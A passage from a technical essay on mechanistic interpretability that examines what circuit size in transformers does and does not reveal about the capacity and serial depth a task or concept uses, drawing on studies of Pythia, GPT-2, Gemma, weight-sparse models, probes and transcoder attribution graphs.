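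A *quasi-minimal* circuit is easier to find. It works, and at least one of its parts is known to be necessary. To find one, a researcher can delete neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why its results are often useful but larger than necessary.

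These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their results are relevant to transformers because transformers contain MLPs, but the results don't show that any particular circuit in GPT-2 small is hard to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

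A published circuit size is therefore normally an upper bound. If a circuit of 26 heads reaches a certain faithfulness, the smallest circuit that does so has at most 26 heads, and the 13-head circuit shows that it can have far fewer. The bound applies only to the same units, inputs, metric and replacement values, and it assumes that the circuit works on new examples. Earlier studies often searched for circuits and tested them on the same sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test sentences so that a circuit couldn't succeed by fitting the sample.

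Even the larger circuit, with 26 heads, probably leaves out heads that the model can use for the task, so 26 isn't an upper bound on the number of relevant components. Wang and colleagues tested for omissions by ablating further heads in both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The results were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

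### Size as a curve against faithfulness

A circuit's size means little without its faithfulness, because the three circuits that each had 3.4 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small ranged from fairly accurate to useless. The clearest way to report size is to run the search at many sizes and plot faithfulness for each. Haklay and colleagues do this for circuits with anywhere from tens of edges to more than a hundred thousand. Readers can then compare two methods or two behaviours at equal faithfulness and see whether the result changes at another threshold.

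The plot also needs a well-chosen measure, and Haklay and colleagues use two. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's, and hard faithfulness is the share of examples on which the circuit and the model predict the same token. A circuit can have high soft faithfulness but low hard faithfulness if it ranks the right answer above one wrong answer but ranks a third token highest.

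Soft faithfulness can also exceed 100 per cent. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their 26-head circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, which is 114 per cent of the full model's 3.56. The 24-head circuit overshoots the model by 0.51 and the 26-head circuit falls short by 0.46, so they are nearly equally faithful by absolute gap. If the only requirement were to recover at least 90 per cent of the model's logit difference, the 24-head circuit would pass and the 26-head circuit would fail.

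The shape of the curve shows how much the threshold matters. If faithfulness rises steeply and then levels off, a wide range of thresholds gives nearly the same circuit size. If it rises slowly throughout, the behaviour has no natural circuit size, and raising the threshold from 85 to 90 per cent might double the count.

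## Does a larger circuit mean that more capacity was spent?

A larger circuit doesn't by itself mean that a network used more capacity on a task. Two circuits for the same task can differ in size because one network has more parts, spreads its concepts over more weights, or was tested on rarer words. Circuit size can also stand for any of three quantities, and a task can be high on one and low on another.

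### Total, marginal and minimal capacity

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and 30 of its heads contribute to the answer. Of these, 22 also serve other tasks, for example by locating the end of a question, and 8 serve only addition. Several of the 30 duplicate each other's work, so 12 well-chosen heads would be enough to get the sums right. If U(T) is the set of parts that contribute to task T in an ordinary run, then

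total capacity = the number of parts in U(T),

marginal capacity = the number of parts in U(T) that no other task uses,

minimal capacity = the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces T at a stated faithfulness.

In this example, total capacity is 30 heads, the number that take part in addition. Marginal capacity is 8 heads, the number that would become free for other uses if the network no longer had to add. Minimal capacity is 12 heads, the fewest that would be enough with this network's weights, though a different network might need fewer.

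The marginal capacity can be smaller than the minimal capacity, as it is here, because even the smallest working circuit may need shared heads. Adding up either total or marginal capacity across tasks doesn't give the capacity they use together. If two tasks use 30 heads each and share 20, they occupy 40 heads together, but their totals add up to 60 and their marginal capacities to 20.

Published circuit sizes are normally upper bounds on minimal capacity. They undercount total capacity because the usual search leaves out duplicate parts, and they overcount marginal capacity because it keeps parts shared with other computations.

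### The same task in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, completing a year with a later one, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. They searched each model for circuits at 154 points during training. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the contrasting input and the original. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

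Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The number of nodes (heads and MLPs) in a circuit, averaged over training, correlated with model size at 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six model sizes in this range, and with six points, only the correlation for years exceeds the threshold of about 0.81 for significance at the 5 per cent level.

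A larger circuit in a larger model doesn't show that the task needed more capacity. All the models except the smallest reached about the same performance, so a network with 160 million parameters can do these tasks roughly as well as one with 2.8 billion. The larger network may divide the work among more heads. If five heads each supply a fifth of the result, a circuit needs four of them to keep 80 per cent, but if twenty heads each supply a twentieth, it needs sixteen. The larger network would then use more heads to get the same result, perhaps by the same method.

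Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm stayed the same while the attention heads carrying it out changed. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that function as another head took it up. For the indirect-object task, they measured the share of the effect at each stage of the algorithm that passed through the expected kinds of head. Once the circuit had formed, these shares were generally above 50 per cent and stayed stable for the rest of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

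Circuit size was less predictable, staying level in some cases and fluctuating a lot in others, with no clear pattern by model or task. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore have circuits of different sizes for the same task, even if both perform it equally well and use the same algorithm.

Nodes also differ in size between models. Pythia-160M has 144 heads of 64 dimensions each, while Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, of 256 dimensions each. A head has four weight matrices, each connecting the residual stream to the head's own dimensions, so its number of weights is

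4 × (dimensions of the stream) × (dimensions of the head).

An attention head has about 197,000 weights in Pythia-160M and about 2.1 million in Pythia-1B, so ten heads in Pythia-160M contain about as many weights as one head in Pythia-1B.

Whether the larger model spends more can also depend on whether we compare counts or shares. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. Multiplying the average shares they report by the number of edges in each network gives the approximate counts:

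| Model | Heads | Edges in the network | Share in the circuit | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

The 1.4B model's circuit has more than five times as many edges as the 70M model's, but those edges make up about a tenth as large a share of its network. Both the count and the share follow the number of possible edges more closely than the number of parameters. The 410M and 1.4B models have equally many possible edges, yet the 410M model's circuit has over 50% more edges. This difference may only reflect the thresholds, which Bayat Makou and colleagues chose separately for each model. The smaller circuit was also less accurate. When they chose the thresholds,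 the 1.4B model's circuit had a KL divergence of 0.50 from the full model, compared with 0.29 for the 410M model's.

Some circuits hardly grow as models get larger. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that induction is carried out by 3 to 6 heads in GPT-2 (depending on the threshold), 11 in Pythia-410M, 3 in Pythia-1B, and 4 in a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The count of 11 comes from a screen of all the model's heads, so it may not be comparable with the others. Still, the low counts in the larger models are evidence against a general rule that circuits grow with scale.

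### Superposition and weight-sparse models

Counting heads treats each head as doing only one thing, but networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In a 64-dimensional space, only 64 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, a network can give each feature its own direction with only a little interference between them.

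Superposition makes component counts overstate the capacity a task uses. Suppose a head represents 200 features in 64 dimensions, and a task uses one of those features. The whole head is counted as part of the task's circuit, although an equal share for one feature would be about a third of a dimension. Ablating the head also disturbs the other 199 features. If that disturbance indirectly harms the task, a circuit search may keep the head even though it contributes almost nothing to the task directly.

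Superposition can also spread one concept over many units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by training transformers on Python code in a way that discourages superposition. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many of them.

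Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training data about equally well. They built 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They counted neurons and single channels as nodes, and nonzero weights between them as edges. For each task, they trained masks to delete as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at or below a target. They replaced each deleted node's activation with its average over the training data. Averaged over tasks, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's at any given task loss.

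The tasks and the required loss were the same for both models, so the difference must come from how the two networks encode and carry out the tasks, or from how the search and the count work on each network. Encoding alone can change an edge count without changing the computation. Suppose a concept lies along one axis of the residual stream and five neurons read it, with one weight each. Rotating the stream's axes can spread the concept over ten of them. If the weights are adjusted to match, the network's output stays the same, apart from details of normalisation, but the five neurons now need 50 weights to read the concept.

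Part of the sixteenfold ratio may come from how edges are counted. Gao and colleagues prune nodes, not edges, so a circuit includes every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. In a dense model, 20 channels and 20 neurons have 400 such weights, even if most of them matter little, while in a sparse model most of the 400 would be zero and wouldn't be counted. The pruning also leaves some unnecessary nodes, so both circuit sizes are upper bounds. If it leaves more of these nodes in dense models, the true ratio is smaller.

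The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, but it solves the task almost perfectly. Two neurons in the first MLP detect a quotation mark and its type, and one head in a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges, and this task uses fewer than a quarter of them. A count of these four components therefore includes connections that the task doesn't use.

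The size of their simplified circuit for telling whether a list is nested inside another is a poor measure of total capacity. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The researchers also merged a few nodes that seemed to duplicate each other, which makes the algorithm easier to understand but removes redundancy from the count.

Sparse models have small circuits but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found that, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits, whereas circuits grew with scale in the Pythia models. Circuit size can therefore rise or fall with scale, depending on how researchers train the network.

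### Circuits that share most of their parts

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how much of a circuit is specific to its task. They studied addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10 per cent of heads and MLPs with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half the examples. Because this procedure largely fixes a circuit's size in advance, the study shows how much circuits overlap but not which task needs more components.

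They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the scoring method passes gradients back through the network, the difference was 5.4 points. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of method changed the list of components more than the choice of task did.

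Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and EAP-IG ranks them so highly that they make up nearly all of the roughly 24 components in a circuit. Any two circuits that each contain 23 of the 26 MLPs must share at least 20, and on average these circuits share about 20 components. Removing nearly every MLP would probably ruin any task, so a gap close to zero is unsurprising in this model.

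The overlap in Llama-3.2-3B is harder to attribute to chance. The addition circuit has about 57 of the model's 700 components and shares an average of 26 with another task's circuit, while two random sets of this size would share about 5. Seventeen components, 14 of them MLPs, belong to all six tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that these MLPs do general work that every task depends on, such as storing facts or putting tokens into a useful form. Subtracting the average pairwise overlap gives the addition circuit a marginal size of about 31 components. Excluding every component that it shares with any of the other five circuits can only lower that number.

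Subtracting shared components doesn't reliably isolate the ones specific to a task, though. For pairs of tasks, Li and Subramani identified the components that appeared in every example's circuit for a task, then removed those that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing a task's exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The scoring method may have included those components by mistake, or they may help with the task only in combination with shared ones.

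The tasks shared almost no individual neurons, however, except for the two sets of science questions. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. So two tasks can depend on the same MLPs but on different neurons inside them. Marginal capacity would then be small if counted in components, but would include nearly all of each circuit if counted in neurons.

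Neuron counts have a different problem, which is that the neurons in a circuit vary from one example to the next. The neurons that recur in at least half the examples typically make up only about 4 per cent of any one example's circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but a task's circuit has 2,242 on average. Neither number is clearly the task's total capacity, because the larger one includes neurons that matter only for a particular question, and the smaller one omits neurons that are essential for some questions but not for most.

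Li and Subramani also tried sparse features in the same model. The average feature circuit had 226 features, a tenth of the number of neurons in the average neuron circuit, and removing it was about equally damaging and equally specific to the task. But for each example, the selection rule kept 10 per cent of all 239,616 neurons and only 10 per cent of the 10,700 to 31,100 features that differed between the original and the contrasting input, which alone makes an example's feature circuit 8 to 22 times smaller. The feature circuits also leave out whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, which is between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer. The smaller count therefore doesn't show that the task takes a tenth of the capacity when measured in features.

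### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also vary within one task. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, the model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words. It then reads the first five words again and should predict the target. The researchers made five versions of the task, four using different ranges of word frequency and one using a mixture. Three samples of each version in each of the five models gave them 75 circuits.

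In the four larger models, circuits were larger for rare words than for common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2 per cent of the edges, compared with 2.5 per cent for the most common words, which made them over a quarter larger. This might suggest that copying a rare word requires extra mechanisms.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five versions and added the edges found for only one. The added edges helped with every version, whereas edges specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the version they came from and by 73 points on the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found for at least three of the five versions closed nearly all of the gap to the full circuit. When the researchers swapped activations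 between versions during a run, the model nearly always produced the word corresponding to the new activation.

These tests would probably have caught a real difference. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying and the other a memorised answer. In six models where ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, they applied the same analysis and found that the two rules' circuits differed in both structure and function.

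Much of the variation is noise from the search. Only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges in Pythia-1.4B's circuits appeared in all three samples of the same version, yet a circuit found on one sample performed about equally well on another. When any one of several routes is enough to produce the output, as in an OR gate, small differences in the examples can determine which route the search keeps.

The difference in size may not be entirely noise, because it was consistent across the four larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Rare words might need more of the same routes to reach the same accuracy, in which case the minimal capacity would differ even though the mechanism was the same. But in a repeat of the study with subject–verb agreement, rare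 words didn't systematically give larger circuits, so the effect may be specific to copying.

### How self-repair distorts the count

In self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect in 2023, later parts of a network compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example. Tigges and colleagues suggest that something similar may keep performance stable when heads change their function during training, though they didn't test this.

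Self-repair usually makes total capacity look too small. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but later heads add 1.8 more than usual when it is ablated. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.2, so a search with a threshold of 0.3 would discard the head. Superposition has the opposite effect, because the count includes whole components even when the task uses only part of them. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal, and their sizes may vary between tasks.

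Counting backup heads can overstate the capacity used. A head that copies the name only when the main name movers are removed doesn't add to the capacity used in an ordinary run, although the network can still use it. The 26-head circuit for indirect objects includes eight such backups. Path patching avoids triggering them because it holds later heads at their normal activations, but it also leaves out what a head contributes through those later heads.

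### Comparisons that circuit size can support

Circuit size is more informative when researchers compare two tasks in one network, using the same method, units, replacement values and faithfulness. Both tasks then have the same number and size of heads available. If one task's circuit is five times as large as the other's at every threshold, that is some evidence that the task needs more of the network. But the network may instead encode one task's concepts compactly and spread out the other's. A weight-sparse model reduces this problem by limiting how far any concept can spread.

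Circuits that meet the same faithfulness threshold may not be equally faithful if their performance is measured differently. Tigges and colleagues required 80 per cent of performance on all four tasks, but measured it by logit difference on two and by probability difference on the other two. If there are only two possible answers and the full model's logit difference is 5, its probability difference is about 0.99. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.1 would keep 80 per cent of that probability difference but 43 per cent of the logit difference. A task measured by probabilities could therefore have a smaller circuit simply because its threshold is easier to meet.

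The threshold also affects circuit size within one network. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved to the next threshold up or down, circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing a series of sizes before the final evaluation and testing the circuit at each one, and uses a series from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. It also recommends reporting the number of components, their units and the ablation rule. Finally, it recommends measuring how well the circuit matches the model separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A circuit that reproduces only the correct answers may be smaller than one that also reproduces the mistakes.

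The ablation rule can determine whether a circuit appears to work. Researchers often keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not only the edges they selected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all versions of the copying task by 85 percentage points. The common edges would then look like a nearly complete circuit, although they recover about 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy when kept alone.

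Repeating the search on new examples shows how large a difference in circuit size has to be to be meaningful. In the copying task, circuit size changed by more than a quarter when only the frequency of the words changed, so a difference of that size between two tasks could come from their vocabulary. Matching the inputs for word frequency, length and format would remove some causes of such differences.

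To estimate how much capacity a task takes away from others, it is better to count only the task-specific parts of its circuit. Researchers would find circuits for a range of other tasks in the same way, subtract the shared parts, and check that ablating the remaining parts harms the task more than it harms the others. Ablating them should also harm the task more than ablating a random set of the same size and type. Addition passed the first of these checks even when whole components were counted. For most other tasks, researchers would have to count neurons or features, because counting whole components misses the parts of a shared MLP that only one task uses.

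The marginal count depends on which tasks are compared. A neuron that seems specific to addition may also help with dates or prices, which the researchers didn't test. Adding tasks can only lower the count, so a count based on six tasks is an upper limit on how many of the circuit's parts serve addition alone.

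## Do depth and circuit size agree on the same representation?

Depth and circuit size can give different estimates of the computation behind the same representation, because a network can often take fewer steps by storing more, or the reverse. A memorised answer takes one lookup, whereas working the answer out from separate facts takes several lookups in a row but may require far less storage.

### Memorising or composing

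A two-hop question, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", names one person and two relations ("mother" and "boss"). With 1,000 people and 10 relations, there are 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible two-hop questions. A network could store all 100,000 answers and find any of them in one lookup. It could instead store the 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 single facts and answer each question with two lookups, using the result of the first in the second.

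An ordinary transformer probably has to store more than 10,000 facts to do this. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) point out in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* that once a transformer has looked up Bob's mother, it can't go back to the layers that hold that fact. It seems to need a second copy of the facts in later layers, for a total of 20,000. One copy would be enough for a network that runs the same layers twice or writes out the intermediate answer as text.

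Picking one person out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Johnston and colleagues start from an earlier finding, by Allen-Zhu and Li, that a well-trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, the three strategies need very different amounts of capacity:

| Strategy | Facts stored | Dependent lookups | Parameters, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every answer | 100,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
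| Compose, with two copies | 20,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
| Compose, with one copy | 10,000 | 2 | 50,000 |

This idealised count leaves out the parts of the network that read the question and pass results along. It also assumes that the facts are random and that the network needs every answer. In real families, the husband of Bob's mother is often his father, so some answers need no extra storage. The network may also need only some of the answers. If it already stores the 10,000 single facts, composing means storing a second copy of all 10,000, so memorising takes less storage when fewer than 10,000 of the two-hop questions ever come up.

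Johnston and colleagues tested which strategy small transformers learn by training networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations and 4 other properties. For each strategy, they calculated how much information a network must have stored to reach its accuracy. Composing with two copies of the facts, one for each hop, fitted the limit of 2 bits per parameter far better than the alternatives. The networks' answers to new questions also fitted this strategy, which can answer a question only if each of its facts has appeared in the same position, as a first or second hop, in other two-hop questions.

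Their linear probes, however, couldn't find the intermediate answer. A researcher with only the probe results might conclude that the networks had memorised the answers in one step, while the storage estimate points to two. The storage estimate also has weaknesses, because it tests the 2-bit limit and the strategy together, and the networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-hop questions.

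Training doesn't always find the strategy that needs the least storage, either. Johnston and colleagues could get some very small networks stuck memorising each two-hop answer separately, although composing the facts would have given better results. Having the facts in suitable layers isn't enough to make a network compose them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers forced a model to store the first-hop facts in earlier layers than the second-hop facts, and it still failed to combine invented facts without writing out the intermediate step.

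Whether the memorising network has the larger circuit depends on the unit of size and the inputs considered. For a single question, the memorising network uses one stored answer, while the composing network uses two stored facts. Across all questions, the memorising network uses 100,000 answers and the composing network uses 20,000 facts. If each lookup fits into one MLP, the memorising circuit has one MLP and the composing circuit has two. So circuit size can agree with depth when counted in MLPs and contradict it when counted in neurons or weights.

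### Early or late, small or large

A concept's onset can be early or late, and its circuit small or large. All four combinations can occur:

| | Small circuit | Large circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early onset | A few detectors respond to particular words | Many detectors or stored answers work in parallel |
| Late onset | A short chain ends in a late layer, or one head copies an early result | A long chain has many parts at each step, or many layers each add a share |

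A slur detector in the first layer would have an early onset and a small circuit. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for a language model's output as a whole. A small subgraph of mostly early-layer nodes can reproduce the most probable part of the model's output distribution.

A memorised table in an early layer gives an early onset, and its circuit is large if it has to cover many questions. Recognising that a word names a city could work this way, with one independent entry per city.

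Gao and colleagues' 12-node circuit for closing strings is close to the case where a representation appears late but needs only a small circuit. A probe at the end of the string could not read the type of quotation mark until an attention head had copied it there, however many layers separated that head from the MLP that detected the type. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is large and produces its representation late, but its longest chain has only about four heads.

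Three of the four combinations of onset and circuit size limit the serial depth. An early onset limits it because few layers have run, and a small circuit limits it because a chain can't have more steps than the circuit has parts, if each part counts as one step. Only a late onset with a large circuit allows a long chain, and the indirect-object circuit shows that even then the chain may be short. The limit from circuit size applies only to the circuit, since the full network may also use a longer route that the search missed.

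Estimates from layer depth and circuit size may still partly agree. For example, Fel and colleagues' layer-based score correlates with an older measure of redundancy, though that measure doesn't count circuit parts.

### Circuits that end at a probe

Comparing depth and circuit size for one representation requires a circuit for the concept itself. Most circuit searches identify what produces an output token, but a model can represent a concept without expressing it. For example, it may recognise a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continue with the harmless word "removed". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* therefore traces circuits back from a linear probe's score.

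The method first replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input x, using a few active features at a time:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b.

Here fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is the direction it writes to, and b is an offset. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP. The study uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

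The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values for one prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can draw an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and contributions as edges. The graph ends at the score

S = θ · x,

where x is the activation at the chosen layer and θ is the probe's direction. To get θ, they subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it, and scale the result to length 1. Finally, they prune the graph to the features that together account for 80 per cent of the effect on the target.

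They did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, with 26 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 16. The reasoning probe distinguishes questions that link several facts from questions that need only one. For each concept, they chose the layer where the average score for positive examples rises most steeply, provided that the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. The table numbers layers from 0, and its graph sizes add the features that serve only the probe to those that also appear in the graph for the next token:

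| Concept | Gemma: layer | Accuracy | Features, roughly | Llama: layer | Accuracy | Features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 356 | 14 | 90.9% | 413 |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 377 | 15 | 63.0% | 280 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | 325 | 9 | 76.5% | 321 |
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 358 | 1 | 55.2% | 23 |

In Gemma, layer and graph size show no clear relation. Toxicity and truthfulness have graphs of almost the same size, though they are eight layers apart. Four concepts are too few to establish a pattern, and graph size depends partly on the pruning rule. In Llama, truthfulness has a very small graph, but the probe is barely better than guessing and only two layers can contribute features. A graph that ends at a later layer can include more features, so layer and size would agree somewhat even if neither measured computation well.

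The depth assigned to toxicity also depends on how depth is defined. Probes can read toxicity from early layers in both models, but its score rises most steeply at layer 22 of Gemma. Two features in Gemma's first layer, each present in about half the prompts, explain much of the score. One responds to insults about mental capacity and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The researchers argue that the steepest rise marks the layer where the model forms the concept, while other layers may only carry it forward. But the later layers may only be amplifying what the first layer detected. The raw score can also rise because activation vectors get longer with depth, so the steep rise at layer 22 is weak evidence of a long computation.

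### What the shape of the graph predicts

The researchers next tested whether a graph's structure predicts the probe's accuracy at the same layer. They computed 35 properties of each graph, such as the number of nodes and the largest edge weight, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. A model made of many small decision trees then predicted the probe's accuracy from these averages. For Gemma, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer number.

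The gap between those figures makes the layer number seem less informative than it is. The baseline predicts the same accuracy for every concept at a given layer, so it can't account for some concepts being easier to probe than others. After the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the baseline reached 0.59 and the graph-based model 0.93.

The graph-based model was also trained on layers next to the ones it was tested on. The graphs of neighbouring layers share most of their features from the early middle of the network onwards, so training on layer 15 makes layer 16 easier to predict. A stricter test on concepts left out of training still gave correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma. In Llama, the correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Llama's main result also fell from 0.81 to 0.34 when the averages were subtracted, with a confidence interval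 that includes zero. The link between graph structure and probe accuracy is therefore well supported in Gemma but doubtful in Llama.

In Gemma, layers with accurate probes tend to have more concentrated graphs, in which a few features carry more of the influence and the strongest edges are stronger. The pattern is clear for toxicity, but for truthfulness only graph density (the share of possible edges that are present) differs significantly. Concentration here means how unequally influence is spread, so a graph of 300 features can be more concentrated than one of 100.

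### Separate circuits for concepts and outputs

The study also tested whether representing a concept and choosing the next token depend on the same features. For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one graph. In Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most probable next token. Removing those found only in the token graph changed that token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8.

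Researchers call such a result a *double dissociation*, because each removal damages one function and spares the other. The pattern was the same for sentiment. For reasoning, the score started below zero on all the test prompts and moved towards zero when the probe's features were removed. Removing the token's features changed the token 92 per cent of the time. Truthfulness was less separable, since removing the probe's features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. In Llama, the token changed every time the token's features were removed and never when the probe's were, but the truthfulness probe had too few features for their removal to have a measurable effect on its score.

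So the size of an output circuit may be a poor estimate of the capacity a concept takes up. But the concept and output circuits overlap more than the dissociation might suggest. Nearly half of Gemma's toxicity graph also appears in the graph for the next token. Removing these shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than removing the features found only in the toxicity graph, and changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 93 per cent.

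These experiments predict a probe's accuracy and identify features that affect its score, but none of them measures serial depth, because they don't count the dependent steps between features. The graphs also describe a model whose MLPs have been replaced by transcoders, so their size and shape depend on that replacement.

### Path length depends on the replacement model

Counting the edges from the input to the target in an attribution graph seems to give a direct estimate of serial depth. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured path length in graphs that end at an output token. They took the absolute contribution of every node to every other node and scaled the contributions into each node to sum to 1. If the matrix A contains these shares, A² gives the influence along paths of two edges, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The average path length from the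 input tokens to the output weights each length by its influence.

The reported average path length is 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. The model being explained was the same in both cases, so its serial depth can't account for the difference.

Most of the shortening in the cross-layer graph may be harmless. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph merges them into features in layer 1. If the later features only repeat the first, counting seven steps overestimates the length of the chain. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't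 show this interaction. If it also occurs in the original model, the shorter path leaves out real steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same results. In the "Imagine" example, a feature for the song might write "John Lennon" to one layer and "Yoko Ono" directly to a later one. The graph would then show two separate lookups, even if the model found Ono through Lennon.

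The transcoder training penalty, which keeps the number of active features small, can encourage this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature grows with its activation times the length of all its output vectors joined together. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined vector of length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a combined length of 4. As long as the penalty grows roughly in proportion to length, the single feature incurs about half the penalty, whether or not the model computes the four outputs independently.

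This casts doubt on the early features in the toxicity graphs too. The layer 0 detectors may determine most of the score, or the cross-layer transcoder may have assigned later computation to them. Repeating the analysis with per-layer transcoders would help tell these possibilities apart.

Attribution graphs of both kinds also omit steps that determine where attention goes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" with an induction head, which depends on a head in an earlier layer. With attention patterns frozen, the graph shows the connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output but not the step that directed attention there. Path length can therefore be too short even when the transcoder reproduces every MLP's output perfectly.

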